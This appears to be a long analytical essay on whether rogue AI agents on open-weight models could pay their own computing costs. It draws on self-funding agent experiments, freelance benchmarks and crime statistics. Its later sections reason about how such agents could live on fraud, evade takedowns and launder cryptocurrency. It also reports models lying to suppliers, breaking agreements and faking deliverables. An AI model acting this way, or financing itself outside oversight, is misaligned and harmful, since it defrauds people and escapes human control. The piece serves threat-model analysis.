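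The evidence on the price of tokens is better than the evidence on the price of finished work. In many trades the price of a job probably falls slowly, because customers have contracts, don't shop around or can't tell whether a cheap supplier is any good. But the same customers would hesitate to hire an unknown seller with no address, so the agent might have to offer a deep discount. Other customers will do the job themselves with a subscription. The blogger thezvi, in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, quotes an OpenAI researcher's boast that $20 a month now buys access to GPT-6.2 Astra, the company's strongest public model. Subscribers can have a manual translated for almost nothing extra, so few will pay a stranger $30 to do it.

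### Contests and routine work

In some lines of business only the best performer gets paid. A trader profits when other people have mispriced something. If a stronger model finds the mispricing and trades first, the price corrects and the weaker model earns nothing, even if its analysis was correct. Competitive bidding works similarly, because a customer who chooses the best of fifty proposals pays nothing for the other forty-nine. If a proposal costs 20 cents to prepare and the agent wins one contract in fifty, it spends $10 on proposals for each contract it wins, before it begins the work. In such contests, running on a model a few months behind the best ones may be enough to ruin the agent.

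Much other work only has to be adequate. Raffi Krikorian, Mozilla's chief technology officer, told Axios that cheaper models are fast and capable enough for many routine tasks, and can cost up to 50 times less. An AI investor predicted that open models would eventually handle 95 per cent of companies' queries. These are an impression and a forecast, but both fit the finding that open models solve some tasks every time at a fraction of the cost. Open models' lag hardly matters for such work. But anyone else can download an adequate model and compete with the agent, so prices should fall fastest for routine work.

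The agent's lawful prospects are therefore best in jobs that a mediocre model can do and that few efficient suppliers have taken up. These jobs might be too small, obscure or new to interest a company. Illegal work may offer similar opportunities, and an agent that steals computing power also avoids paying rent for it.

### Does comparative advantage guarantee a living?

One might object that even the least productive worker has something to sell. Under the principle of comparative advantage, two parties can both gain from trade even when one is better at everything, if each specialises in what it gives up least to produce.

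Suppose a firm's GPU can produce either ten translations or five software fixes in an hour, while a rogue agent's can produce four translations or one fix. The firm is faster at both, but it gives up half a fix for each translation it produces, while the agent gives up only a quarter of one. The firm should therefore write fixes and buy translations from the agent. If a fix sells for $2, both are better off trading at any price between 50 cents and $1 per translation than doing both jobs themselves.

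At those prices the agent earns between $2 and $4 an hour. If its GPU and other expenses come to $5 an hour, it loses money even though the trade benefits both sides. Comparative advantage compares trading with not trading, and assumes that both parties already exist and have their resources. An unsponsored agent has to buy its resources every hour, and firms can outbid it when GPUs are scarce. If it can cover its expenses by translating, that is because GPUs are cheap, not because of comparative advantage. Horses faced the same difficulty when tractors arrived, because on most farms the work they could still do was no longer worth the price of their feed.

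### A simulated labour market

Chiu, Zhang and van der Schaar (2026), in *When AI Agents Compete for Jobs*, a study first released in December 2025, simulated a freelance marketplace in which all the workers are AI agents. In the experiment that compared language models, each run lasted 100 rounds and the platform posted 16 jobs per round. In every round an agent either bid for jobs, naming a price for each, or gave up the chance of income to train in one type of work. Customers could not see an agent's skill. They saw its public rating for that type of job and its price. The platform scored each bid as

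$$U = q^{0.6}\,x^{-0.4}$$

where $q$ is the rating and $x$ is the price as a share of the customer's budget. It then added some random variation and matched jobs to bidders, with at most three jobs per agent in a round.

This scoring rule lets an agent make up for a poor rating by charging less. An agent with half its rival's rating has to charge about 35 per cent of the rival's price to get the same score. If the rival charges $30, that means about $10.60, which would still leave the rogue agent in the earlier example a good profit. If the rival charges $2.50, it means 88 cents, far below the agent's costs. But the weights of 0.6 and 0.4 are the researchers' assumption, and real customers may care more about reputation.

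Eight language models competed with two simple bidding programs. The table gives averages over ten runs.

| Bidder | Weights | Share of the market | Average winning bid, as a share of the budget | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | Open | 15.0% | 0.55 | 92.6% |
| GPT-5 | Closed | 14.2% | 0.74 | 58.9% |
| GLM-4.5 | Open | 13.0% | 0.78 | 55.8% |
| Qwen3-235B | Open | 12.7% | 0.87 | 47.1% |
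| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Closed | 10.9% | 0.73 | 52.6% |
| DeepSeek 3.1 | Open | 9.9% | 0.79 | 44.6% |
| Kimi K2 | Open | 9.6% | 0.76 | 50.4% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | Open | 3.7% | 0.86 | 18.6% |
| Fixed program: specialist | – | 7.1% | 0.91 | 33.7% |
| Fixed program: greedy | – | 5.2% | 0.80 | 21.9% |

GPT-OSS-120B, an open model, came first by undercutting all the others, although it scores only 141 on Epoch's index, compared with 150 for GPT-5. But the experiment could hardly have shown the weakness that sceptics have in mind, because the models chose their bids and their training but did not do the jobs in the main experiments. The simulation calculated the quality of the work from a made-up skill level, so a model that was bad at coding had no disadvantage in coding jobs. An agent's reward was also the sum of its fees, with nothing subtracted for computing, which made bidding 55 per cent of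 the budget an excellent strategy. The same bid may be ruinous for an agent that has to pay for its computing. The result does suggest that skill at pricing can matter separately from skill at the work, and that a weaker model may be good at pricing.

Other experiments in the study give the sceptics more support. When the platform published the winning prices, the agents undercut one another, prices fell and stayed low, and the agents trained less. The sceptics expect the same of real markets. Chiu and colleagues also tested what happens when one agent can take many jobs at once, as AI agents can but people cannot. The agents in this experiment bid at random, and those with the best ratings took a disproportionate share of the work. With a single type of job, the Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality that runs from 0 (equal shares) towards 1 (one party has everything), was 0.70. With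 64 types of job and a separate rating for each, it fell to 0.24, because agents could specialise. A market in which a few agents do most of the standard work but specialists can still find jobs would be compatible with the small-share claim, but it gives little support to the no-survival claim.

The simulation gives an agent with no history the average rating for its type of work, so one that lost its account could come back under a new name and do reasonably well. No platform in the simulation closes accounts, and no agent has to hide. The researchers describe their market as a controlled testbed, not a model of a complete labour market. The simulation provides no evidence on whether an agent could cover its costs.

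### Do pauses at the frontier narrow the gap?

If the leading labs hold back their best models, lawful firms lose some of their advantage. OpenAI paused part of its training for two weeks in the summer of 2026 and paused more of it in September. Reuters reported at the end of that month that the company had shelved the release of GPT-6.1 Astra.

Competition for ordinary work depends on the models that firms can buy. A model kept inside a laboratory takes no customers from a rogue agent unless the laboratory uses it to run a business. Raschka's index counts only publicly available models, and he notes that laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier in private. Withholding a model immediately narrows the gap in points between open and closed models, but affects the lag in days only later. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when it was released because Fable 5.1 had reached the same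 score on 1 September, so nothing OpenAI withheld in October could have changed that lag. The pauses would shorten the lag only for later open models, by delaying the date when a closed model first reached their scores.

By late 2026 the public frontier was moving quickly again. Fable 5.1 stood at 166 on Epoch's index in October (Mantell and Stewart 2026, *The Epoch Brief*), and its successor, Fable 5.2, had set a record of 174 by 11 November (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). That 8-point gain is as large as the average gap between open and closed models in the spring. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra to the public later in November. The pauses probably narrowed the gap only briefly, if at all.

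Tom's Hardware reports that tighter American rules on renting GPUs to Chinese companies have left developers of open models with less computing power, and that these models' lag behind the frontier could grow to nine months, from between three and six. The estimate is speculative, and part of the current gap on the Intelligence Index comes from a change in how Artificial Analysis calculates the index. The article also describes how restricting access to frontier models could slow the progress of open models, and so hold back rogue agents running on them. Many people in the industry believe that Chinese laboratories rely on distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one, though several of the laboratories deny it. Anthropic has strengthened its defences against the practice, and competitors cannot distil a frontier model that nobody outside the company can use.

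Some releases are restricted only for particular skills. A company that refuses advanced hacking requests from the public can still sell the same model for bookkeeping, so the restriction doesn't hurt the agent's lawful competitors. Open models were behind on cyber tasks anyway. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes Kimi K3 as performing significantly below the newest frontier models.

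A pause would have to last much longer to greatly improve the agents' prospects. If open models are three or four months behind, the leading laboratories would have to stop improving their public models for about that long before open models caught up. Open developers would also have to keep up their pace without better models to learn from. Even with equally capable models, rogue agents would still have to pay for concealment, while lawful firms could run the same open model without that expense.

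## What have agents earned when left to pay their own way?

Since the end of 2024, researchers and hobbyists have given AI agents real money and left them to earn an income. Nearly all of these agents spent far more than they earned. Most ran on closed models and had people to open accounts for them, so earning was easier than it would be for a rogue agent on an open model, although most were also held back by having to earn honestly.

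### Agents that had to earn their keep

*OpenLife* (Masumori, Doi and colleagues, 2026) ran six agents for about twelve weeks in spring 2026 with no task except to keep themselves going. Two used Claude Sonnet 4.6, two used Gemini 3.1 Pro and one used GPT-5.4, all closed models. The sixth, called nyx, used a small open model, Gemma 4 26B. Every model call reduced an agent's budget, and an agent with nothing left would stop. The researchers deleted a standard instruction not to pursue self-preservation, replication or resources. They opened accounts, repaired failures and built tools that the agents asked for, but otherwise let the agents decide what to do each day.

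The agents started with a fixed balance of $600, and none earned enough to keep going before it ran out. From 9 May the researchers kept them running with an allowance of $15 a day. On day 85 a stranger paid $5 for a book of essays by sami, one of the agents using Claude. Masumori and colleagues count this as the first money any of the six earned outside an assigned task, so nyx had earned no such money by then. Sami would have had to sell three copies a day to replace the allowance.

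Some of the early spending was wasted. A timer woke the agent every five minutes, dozens of times a night, at a few cents each time. Waking up and going back to sleep used most of the day's budget until the researchers lengthened the interval.

Sami has also published its own accounts. In *79 Days, $2,370 Spent, $50 Earned*, written under the name samiopenlife, it attributed the $50 to a single contract in its second week to build a bot for an early client. It then wrote for the programming site dev.to for about a month, until the site banned it. The Japanese platform Zenn suspended it. It lost every job it bid for on NEAR Agent Market, and its listing on another marketplace, ClawGig, brought no work.

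These figures don't match the researchers'. The $2,370 is exactly 79 days at $30 a day, which suggests that the agent multiplied out a budget instead of adding up its bills, and Masumori and colleagues give $15 a day. Somebody may have arranged the $50 job for the agent, which would explain why the researchers treat the later $5 as its first self-earned income. The post also advertises essays from "a year" of reflection, although the agent was 79 days old. By its own unaudited figures, sami earned about 2 per cent of what it spent.

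Masumori and colleagues blame agent software that was not yet good enough to sustain self-directed work, and an internet that offered the agents almost no way to earn. They add that a model that is competent at solving problems it is given is much worse at finding, unprompted, the problems it could solve to keep itself running.

In February 2026 the developer Sigil Wen announced an AI that he said paid for its own existence, improved itself and replicated without human intervention. His Automaton, which runs on a system called Conway, is built to stop when its wallet is empty. That gives it a reason to earn money, but Cryptoast's *Un agent IA autonome qui « finance sa propre existence » avec x402 ?* reports no earnings, and without figures for income and costs there is no evidence that any Automaton has done so. The article also reports an objection from Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of Ethereum,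 that such supposedly sovereign agents still depend on models run by centralised companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic. An open model would remove that dependence.

Hobbyists have published diaries of similar attempts. In Running Unattended's *A business with nobody at the desk*, an AI called Tally has $100 and 60 days to earn $10,000. An agent called AgentForge reports on its own business in *Day 2/90*, as does one called Jarvis in *Day 10*. *30 days building with Clawdbot* describes a person and a Claude agent working as partners.

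| Diary | Time elapsed | Revenue | What it had to earn | Human help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Running Unattended | 2 days | $0 | $10,000 in 60 days | Owner opened the accounts and supplied a prepaid card |
| AgentForge | 2 days | $0 | $300 a month, within 90 days | Owner supplied a server and access to Claude |
| Jarvis | 10 days | $0 | $500 in 60 days | Owner supplied email, a browser and a way to take payments |
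| *30 days building with Clawdbot* | 30 days | $47 | $411 a month | Owner worked alongside the agent |

Two days, or even ten, are too few to judge a business. Running Unattended's figures are for 30 September 2026, when the site had 24 visitors and nobody had yet signed up for its newsletter. Its only product cost $39, so it needed 257 sales to reach its target. Tally also reported spending nothing while working several sessions a day, so somebody else was paying for the model, and even a profit in its ledger would not show that it could meet the break-even condition.

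Several of these agents offered similar products. Tally offered a guide to running an agent like itself, and Jarvis offered a $97 blueprint for an agent business. Operation Talon reported in *Day 10* that it had 25 products and had made one sale, of a $29 playbook. On its second day, Tally found another AI that had offered similar kits for about 200 days without earning any revenue. Competition may explain the poor sales, since any number of agents can write such a guide in an afternoon, but it is just as likely that hardly anyone wanted one.

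### Living off speculators

The agents of Spore.fun brought in much larger sums. *Spore in the Wild* (Hu and Rong, 2025) is a study of this experiment, which a team at the computing network Phala launched in December 2024. Each agent, driven by a large language model, issued its own meme coin, a cryptocurrency that people buy mostly to speculate on. It promoted the coin on X and paid for its computing from the proceeds. The agents ran inside trusted execution environments, sealed areas of a processor that even the machine's owner cannot read or alter. If the total value of an agent's coin reached $500,000, the agent launched offspring with slightly different settings. If the coin did not reach that value within a set time, such as 14 days, the agent's program was supposed to delete it.

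The original agent had two children, and the next three generations numbered six, four and one. All 13 descendants were gone by 18 May 2025, so the lineage had not replaced its losses. The original was still running after almost five months and had $114,072 in its wallet, enough to rent four GPUs for more than three years at Segerie's price of $1 per GPU per hour. If it could spend that money, it had easily met the break-even condition.

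Trading bots and human speculators known as snipers did much of the damage. They watched the wallets that paid for new launches and bought up each new coin's initial supply before ordinary buyers could. The project changed its launch procedure twice in response, and eventually had agents start several coins, abandon those that attracted suspicious buying, and announce a coin's address only when its buyers looked genuine. The fastest competitor won, as sceptics would expect, but probably none of the snipers needed a better language model.

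The income also depended on a craze. One of the developers recalled that demand was so high that people put large sums into the first two children's coins almost as soon as they existed. An earlier agent, Terminal of Truths, had persuaded the investor Marc Andreessen to give it $50,000 in Bitcoin, and its coin peaked at a valuation of $1 billion in December 2024. Later agents can hardly count on similar demand, because people were paying for the novelty and the chance to resell at a higher price.

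### Running a shop

Agents put in charge of small shops have lost money, even though they didn't have to invent a business and had customers close by. In mid-2025, Anthropic and the testing company Andon Labs ran Project Vend, in which Claude managed stock, prices and orders at a small office shop in San Francisco for several weeks. The shop lost money at first because of an ill-judged discount scheme and other errors, according to IntuitionLabs. In a similar test at a newspaper's offices, one agent ran a kiosk and a second acted as chief executive, with $1,000 to start. Futurism reports that the kiosk was financially ruined after ordering a PlayStation 5, several bottles of wine and a live fish.

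Newer models do better in simulations. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* describes a test in which an agent runs a vending machine for a simulated year and must deal with crooked suppliers, failed deliveries and refund requests. The agent starts with $500 and pays a $2 daily fee, according to ccm-design-engineer.netlify.app's *Vending-Bench 2 Tests AI Long-Term Business Coherence*.

In the summer of 2026, Andon Labs had Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and the open model Kimi K3 run competing vending machines on a simulated busy street. The models could email one another under pseudonyms. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) reports that Opus 5 finished with the highest average balance, $11,182. GPT-5.6 Sol suggested a minimum price and soon sold below it. Opus 5 went further, breaking 11 agreements and lying to suppliers, according to *AI Model Cheats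 Its Way to Top Score in Vending Machine Simulation* (2026). Kimi K3's loss fits the view that open models would be outcompeted, but GPT-5.6 Sol, a strong closed model, also lost, and Opus 5 owed at least part of its lead to cheating.

These simulations leave out most of what stopped the OpenLife agents. The operator has premises, a bank account, and passers-by who will buy from any machine that is stocked and reasonably priced. *AutoVend* (2026) gives the agent even more to start with: 20 machines and $40,000 in cash, money that an unsponsored agent would first have to obtain.

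### Freelance work

The Remote Labor Index tests whether agents can do work that clients have already paid people for. The Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit, and Scale Labs built it from 240 projects supplied by freelancers on Upwork. The projects include floor plans, animated advertisements and audio editing. People took a median of 11.5 hours to complete a project. The median price was $200 and the average was $633.

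An agent gets the client's brief and files. Three human evaluators then compare its work with the professional's and vote on whether it meets the brief at least as well, so that a reasonable client would accept it. Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* reports 94.4 per cent agreement between evaluators. It also found that in early tests, nearly half of the failures involved amateurish work and more than a third involved incomplete work, such as videos cut short or missing files.

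In *Remote Labor Index* (October 2025), the best agent succeeded on 2.5 per cent of freelance projects. Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that about eight months later Claude Fable 5 reached 15.8 per cent, Opus 4.8 reached 8.3 per cent and GPT-5.5 reached 6.3 per cent. (The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* gives 16.1 per cent for Fable 5, based on the 218 of 240 projects graded by then.) Fable 5 has since had two successors, so the best models can probably do more now.

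The researchers allowed $50 of computing per attempt, or $150 for Fable 5. If the agents had spent all of it, each success would have cost about $600 with Opus 4.8 and $950 with Fable 5, against an average job price of $633. Those costs are upper limits, because the budgets were set so that most attempts would finish within them. An agent that chose its jobs could do much better than the average. Early successes were concentrated in audio work, logos and other images, report writing and data retrieval. If an agent spends $50 per attempt on jobs it completes half the time, each success costs $100, which is half the median job price.

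To choose which projects to deliver, an agent would need to know which ones were good. The Center for AI Safety tried replacing its human evaluators with an AI judge, which accepted 17.9 per cent of GPT-5.5's projects, almost three times as many as people did. In one project, GPT-5.5 had made a crude 3D model of a bathroom and used an image generator to fake an attractive picture of it. An agent that judged its own work this poorly would deliver many failed projects.

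It would also have to find the work. The index leaves out projects that need direct contact with a client, and every agent starts with an assigned job. Brand and Burnham (2026) point out in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* that tasks of this kind are well defined and fairly self-contained, so a high score wouldn't mean that AI could do a whole occupation.

The index's leaderboard has no open-weight models on it, and other tests of professional work give mixed evidence of how they would do. In Surge AI's *DAYJOB*, a test of tax work, Claude Sonnet 5.5 passed 10.8 per cent of attempts, while the open models GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3 passed 0.4 per cent and none. In Snorkel AI's *Knowledge Work*, which has 122 tasks from many industries, the open model Kimi K3.1 Pro passed 43.4 per cent and the leader, Gemini 4 Carbon, passed 45.9 per cent, a difference of three tasks. An agent running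 on an open model might therefore be nearly competitive in some trades but unable to find work in others.

### How much do agents buy from one another?

If human customers are hard to find, agents might sell to other agents. The best evidence about this market comes from x402, a system that lets programs pay for web services as they use them. The server quotes a price and the program signs a payment, usually in USDC, a cryptocurrency pegged to the dollar. An intermediary called a facilitator then records the payment on a blockchain and covers the transaction fee. Because the payer doesn't pay this fee, anyone can make millions of payments between their own wallets at almost no cost.

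Ling, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *How Agentic Is Agentic Commerce?*, examined 280 days of x402 payments on the Base blockchain, up to June 2026. They found 136.7 million payments worth $44.1 million and checked whether the money reached anyone outside the payer's cluster of wallets. In 21.2 per cent of the payments, a wallet paid itself or the money went round a closed loop. Another 63.8 per cent stayed within a cluster of linked wallets, which might be fake activity or a company's internal bookkeeping. The remaining 15 per cent went to an apparently separate party.

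The researchers could show that $187,861 had reached services listed in the system's public catalogue. At most $20.3 million of the payments could have been genuine, because the rest were provably circular. If sellers had spent all their income on GPUs at a dollar an hour, $187,861 would have kept about 28 running over those 280 days, and $20.3 million would have kept about 3,000 running. Of the 811 recipients named in the catalogue, 624 had ever been paid, and their median total earnings were $3.96.

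The market had not obviously grown by August, when *The Web4 Agent Economy* (Jin, Wu and colleagues, 2026) counted 11.6 million x402 payments on Base in 30 days. The payments totaled $639,049, an average of 5.5 cents each, and went to 84,314 sellers. The average seller received $7.58 for the month, while renting one GPU at a dollar an hour would cost $720. Jin and colleagues did not try to separate real payments from manufactured ones, so the true average per seller may be much lower.

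Agents can also earn money through ordinary marketplaces or by trading, so these figures aren't an upper limit on what agents can earn overall. Not all x402 sellers are agents, since an ordinary company can charge for data in the same way. But for now, trade between agents is far too small to support many of them, whatever model they run on.

### Why the agents failed

Weak capability explains the failures in the shops and most of those in the Remote Labor Index. An agent that orders a PlayStation for a snack kiosk can fail even without competitors. One OpenLife agent accepted an access key from an unsolicited email and ran a command with it before checking who the sender was. If the sender had been malicious, this could have emptied the agent's wallet.

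Lack of customers was the more common problem for agents that could produce something saleable. Hardly anyone came to look at Sami's essays, Jarvis's blueprint or Tally's guide. This is partly another weakness of the agents, because finding out what people want and getting their attention are skills. But people who start online businesses often have the same trouble.

Identity and access barriers cut sami off from some of its channels, and dev.to and Zenn banned it without giving a reason. Masumori and colleagues list phone verification, CAPTCHAs and unreliable logins among the obstacles, even though people were available to open accounts. The bans support the premise that platforms exclude agents, but they don't show that a better supplier took sami's customers.

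There is little direct evidence of competition, which is central to the sceptical argument. The snipers on Spore.fun are the clearest case. Sami's rejected bids could be another if the jobs went to stronger agents, but sami thought the marketplace was not yet matching agents with much work. Most of the agents that failed ran on models from Anthropic, Google or OpenAI, the kind a lawful firm would use, so the open-weight lag cannot explain their losses.

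Apart from Spore.fun's original agent, these tests are consistent with the claim that rogue agents would not survive, but mostly for reasons that may not last. If agents fail because they are incompetent, better models, including open ones, will help them. The rise from 2.5 to 15.8 per cent in eight months suggests how quickly this could happen. Sceptics predict that firms would then undercut the agents, but this is largely untested because few of these agents got far enough to have customers a competitor could take.

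### Dishonest income and unpublished results

Most of these tests measure only what an agent can earn honestly. Tally's rules forbid spam, fake reviews and pretending to be human. The OpenLife researchers monitored their agents and could halt any of them, and had seen no harmful escalation or attempts to bypass containment. A rogue agent would not have to work within these limits. Opus 5's success in the vending simulation suggests that lying can be profitable, at least where nobody punishes it, so most of these tests probably understate what a dishonest agent could earn.

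The published results are also a skewed sample. A post about failure can be an advertisement, and sami's post about its losses ends by asking readers to buy a $5 collection of essays. An owner whose agent has found a profitable niche has good reason to keep quiet, because publicity would attract imitators. Publicized successes tend to have something to sell too. Indie Hackers' *Growing a fully-autonomus business to a $500k/mo in 3 months* profiles Polsia, which sells a product that starts and runs businesses automatically and reports half a million dollars a month in revenue. Polsia has a human founder and earns its money from people who want an AI to run a business for them, so its revenue doesn't show that those businesses make any money.

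## Does crime offer a living that legitimate firms leave open?

Lawful firms can push the price of a translation down until a rogue agent can't cover its costs, but they don't compete for the proceeds of fraud. A commenter on *The Agentic Clusterfuck* called this the biggest problem in the scenario. However many honest automated businesses open, they won't use up the opportunities for scams or for ransomware, which locks a victim's files until the victim pays.

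Crime also takes away one of the agent's handicaps, the cost of concealment, because its competitors have to hide too.

### How much money is there?

People and businesses, mostly American, reported losing $20.9 billion to online crime in 2025, 26 per cent more than the year before, according to the FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026). Fraud made up 85 per cent of the total. The table shows some of the FBI's categories, with average losses calculated from its totals. Phishing means using fake messages or websites to get people's passwords and other details.

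| Type of crime | Complaints | Reported losses | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Business email compromise | 24,768 | $3.05 billion | $123,000 |
| Investment fraud | 72,984 | $8.65 billion | $118,500 |
| Fake technical or customer support | 47,794 | $2.13 billion | $44,700 |
| Romance and confidence fraud | 23,159 | $929 million | $40,100 |
| Ransomware | 3,611 | $32 million | $9,000 |
| Extortion | 89,129 | $122 million | $1,370 |
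| Phishing and spoofing | 191,561 | $216 million | $1,130 |

Chainalysis, a company that traces cryptocurrency payments, counts what scammers receive worldwide. Its head of cyber threat intelligence told a US Senate committee in January 2026 that scams had taken at least $14 billion in cryptocurrency in 2025, and that the figure would probably pass $17 billion as the company identified more scams (Burns Koven (2026), in *Written Testimony of Jacqueline Burns Koven*). This figure can't be added to the FBI's total because the two overlap. Complaints involving cryptocurrency account for $11.4 billion of the losses reported to the FBI.

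Both totals are probably too low. The FBI calls its own ransomware figure artificially low, since some victims report an attack without naming a loss and the figure normally leaves out lost business and repairs. Marrinan (2026) reports in *Crypto crime, caveats & clarity* that firms like Chainalysis count only what they can prove with more than 99 per cent accuracy. Older estimates were too high. Herley and Florêncio (2008) calculated in *A Profitless Endeavor* that public estimates overstated phishing losses by as much as fifty times, because they extrapolated from surveys in which the share of victims was smaller than the margin of error. The FBI avoids that mistake by adding up complaints, but its figure still depends largely on what victims say they lost.

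Offenders keep less than their victims lose. When victims report a transfer quickly, the FBI asks banks to freeze the money. It did this in 3,900 cases in 2025 and stopped $679 million of the $1.16 billion that thieves tried to take. Accomplices and money launderers take a share of what gets through. Scammers also pay for staff, lists of phone numbers, fake websites and social media accounts. Some losses, such as the cost of cleaning up after a data breach, never reach a criminal.

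Even so, a tiny part of this money could support a population of agents. A thousandth of $17 billion is $17 million, which would rent about 1,900 GPUs for a year at Segerie's price of a dollar an hour each. At four dollars an hour per GPU, it would pay for a year's use of about 60 of the eight-GPU servers that a model the size of Kimi K3 needs. These agents would use a negligible share of the world's computing power, but their existence would refute the claim that rogue agents cannot survive.

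### Why easy crime pays poorly

Herley and Florêncio, two researchers at Microsoft, compared phishing to fishing in waters that anyone may enter. The supply of people who can be tricked out of their money is limited and takes time to recover. No phisher can fence it off, so newcomers keep arriving until the average return is no better than they could get elsewhere. If $E$ is the total effort of all phishers in hours, $H(E)$ is the amount they can take year after year, and $a$ is the cost of an hour's effort, including the wage the phisher gives up, then entry stops when

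$$\frac{H(E)}{E} = a$$

Suppose that $H(E) = E(10 - E)$, where $E$ is effort in millions of hours and $H$ is takings in millions of dollars. If an hour costs $4, competing phishers put in 6 million hours and take $24 million, which just covers their costs. A single gang that controlled all phishing would put in only 3 million hours, take $21 million and keep $9 million as profit. If better software cuts the cost of an hour to $1, competing phishers put in 9 million hours, their total takings fall to $9 million, and they still make no profit.

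Total takings fall in this example because phishers had already overfished. If an hour had cost $8 to begin with, they would have taken $16 million, and cutting the cost to $4 would have raised this to $24 million. Online fraud as a whole seems closer to this second case, since reported losses have risen every year since 2020 while tools have become cheaper. Phishing looks more like the first. The FBI received 299,000 complaints about it in 2023 and 192,000 in 2025, and the average loss is the smallest in the table. (That average may understate what phishing earns, because a stolen password can lead to a crime that the FBI counts under another heading.)

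The average phisher made hundreds of dollars a year, according to Dark Reading's *Phishing A Low-Paying, Low-Skills Job*, while one GPU at a dollar an hour costs $8,760 a year. An agent can send far more messages than a person, but so can anyone else with the same software, and better filters would reduce the income from each message.

The model also implies that as costs fall, offenders with low costs drive out those with high costs, which helps the agent. A human phisher's largest cost is usually the wage they could earn in another job. An agent gives up no wage, so it could remain in frauds that pay too little to interest people. Its rivals there would mostly be AI agents run by people, with running costs just as low.

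Those people may carry on even without a profit. Herley and Florêncio note that people stay in a losing trade when they are gambling on a lucky break or have been misinformed about their prospects. An owner who believes a scam bot is about to pay off can keep funding it for months. If enough owners do this, returns will settle below everyone's running costs, and an agent with no sponsor will run out of money before the owners do.

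New crimes can pay well for a while. In the 1620s, English privateers who plundered Spanish and French ships earned more than the model predicts, partly because outsiders underestimated how much bullion the Spanish ships carried. Within four years, competitors had driven out the excess profit. An agent that kept finding new frauds could live on these temporary profits, but it would have to find each fraud before better-equipped criminals did.

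### Competing with organised crime

Sceptics reply that cartels and hostile intelligence agencies would corner the criminal market, which fairly describes the most lucrative frauds. Cryptocurrency investment scams cost Americans $7.2 billion in 2025, and the FBI attributes them largely to organised groups in Southeast Asia that force trafficked people to run the scams. North Korea has reportedly sent out thousands of people to get remote IT jobs under false pretences, and their earnings help pay for its weapons programme. A rogue agent that hid its identity to take remote jobs would be copying this scheme.

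These groups also use AI. Burns Koven compared scams whose wallets had paid Chinese sellers of AI tools, such as face-swapping software and language models, with scams whose wallets had not. The scams with AI links took an average of $3.2 million each, against $719,000 for the others. Their median daily revenue was $4,838, against $518. They also received about nine times as many payments per day, so their higher daily revenue seems to come from more payments rather than larger ones. This is only a correlation, since a large and successful group can better afford such tools.

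The eight-GPU server costs $768 a day at four dollars per GPU per hour. Revenue from the median scam without a link to AI sellers would not cover that, though it would easily cover four GPUs at a dollar an hour each. The scam figures are revenue before wages and laundering costs, and they come from scams large enough for Chainalysis to trace.

Tool sellers also take some of the gains. *Mass texts and EZ-Pass phishing* (Garcia, 2026) reports that a Chinese-backed criminal network was largely responsible for the texts about unpaid road tolls that millions of Americans received in 2025. Burns Koven says the senders used software from the vendor Lighthouse, which offers hundreds of templates for fake websites and accepts cryptocurrency. Criminals used it to set up about 200,000 sites in 20 days. An agent with a cryptocurrency wallet could presumably buy such tools too, so they give organised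 groups little lasting advantage over it. But the tools also make entry easier, which lowers what each user earns.

The sceptics' reply leaves out a difference between criminal and lawful competition. In a lawful market, the price settles at the costs of firms that nobody is trying to shut down. Criminals all lose accounts, servers and money to the police and the banks, and they quit if crime doesn't earn them enough to replace what they lose. Suppose a scam costs $50 a day to run, and takedowns destroy an average of $200 worth of accounts and servers every ten days, or $20 a day. If the owner also wants $15 a day for the trouble, returns can't stay below $85 a day. A rogue agent with the same costs needs only $70, because it has no owner to pay. It could cover its expenses, replace itself after each shutdown, and have $15 a day left for growth.

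Competition alone is therefore not enough to exclude the agent from crime. For the sceptics to be right, the agent must also earn less from crime than its rivals, by more than those rivals pay their owners. In the example, the agent's lineage dies out if having no human accomplices reduces its earnings by more than $15 a day. A loss that large is plausible for fraud that needs people. Some scammers send couriers to collect gold or cash from victims, and the FBI recorded losses of $312 million from only about 725 complaints of this kind. An agent would have to hire the courier. On the other hand, a human gang, unlike an agent, has to pay its members for the risk of prison. Joint operations with the Indian police led to about 175 arrests over fraudulent call centres in 2025.

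### Getting the money out

Florêncio and Herley (2011) argue in *Is Everything We Know About Password-Stealing Wrong?* that stealing a password is much easier than turning it into money. American banks must refund customers when a thief uses a stolen password to transfer their money, so they allow transfers by password only where they can reverse them. The thief therefore needs a mule, who receives the stolen money and forwards it by an irreversible method. Many mules think they have found a real job.

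In their example, a thief sends $9,000 from a victim's account to a mule, who keeps $900 and wires $8,100 to the thief. When the fraud comes to light, the victim's bank refunds the victim and takes the $9,000 back from the mule. The mule is now down $8,100, so the thief's gain has in effect come from the mule.

So a scarcity of mules limits the size of this business. Florêncio and Herley quote one industry estimate that there could be 10,000 stolen logins for every one that the available mules could handle. They also observe that thieves offered logins for 5 per cent of the account balance or less. At that price, whoever steals the login to a $9,000 account gets at most $450, and the rest goes to whoever can empty the account. An agent that was good at stealing passwords but bad at managing people would get only the seller's share.

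Florêncio and Herley (2016), in *Phishing and Money Mules*, cite phishers' choice of targets as further evidence. PayPal attracted 40 per cent of phishing sites in 2007. The four largest American financial firms held trillions of dollars, but their customers' savings were much harder to move, and together they attracted less than 1 per cent of attacks.

Both papers describe American bank accounts around 2010, and the one on password-stealing makes no claim beyond them. Victims of investment scams now often send cryptocurrency themselves, and no bank can reverse the payment, so the thief doesn't need a mule at that stage. An agent might also need less laundering than a human thief, who eventually wants money to spend in shops. The agent mainly wants computing power, and it could pay a host in cryptocurrency if the host didn't ask where the money came from.

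But a thief's cryptocurrency is not safe, because anyone can follow payments on a public blockchain and exchanges can freeze suspect funds. Burns Koven thinks this should put fraudsters at a fundamental disadvantage. In 2026 the US Department of Justice announced in *Scam Center Strike Force Takes Major Actions Against Southeast Asian Scam Centers* that the authorities had restrained $700 million in cryptocurrency and seized 503 scam websites. The restrained money equals about 4 per cent of one year's estimated takings from scams, though it may have built up over several years.

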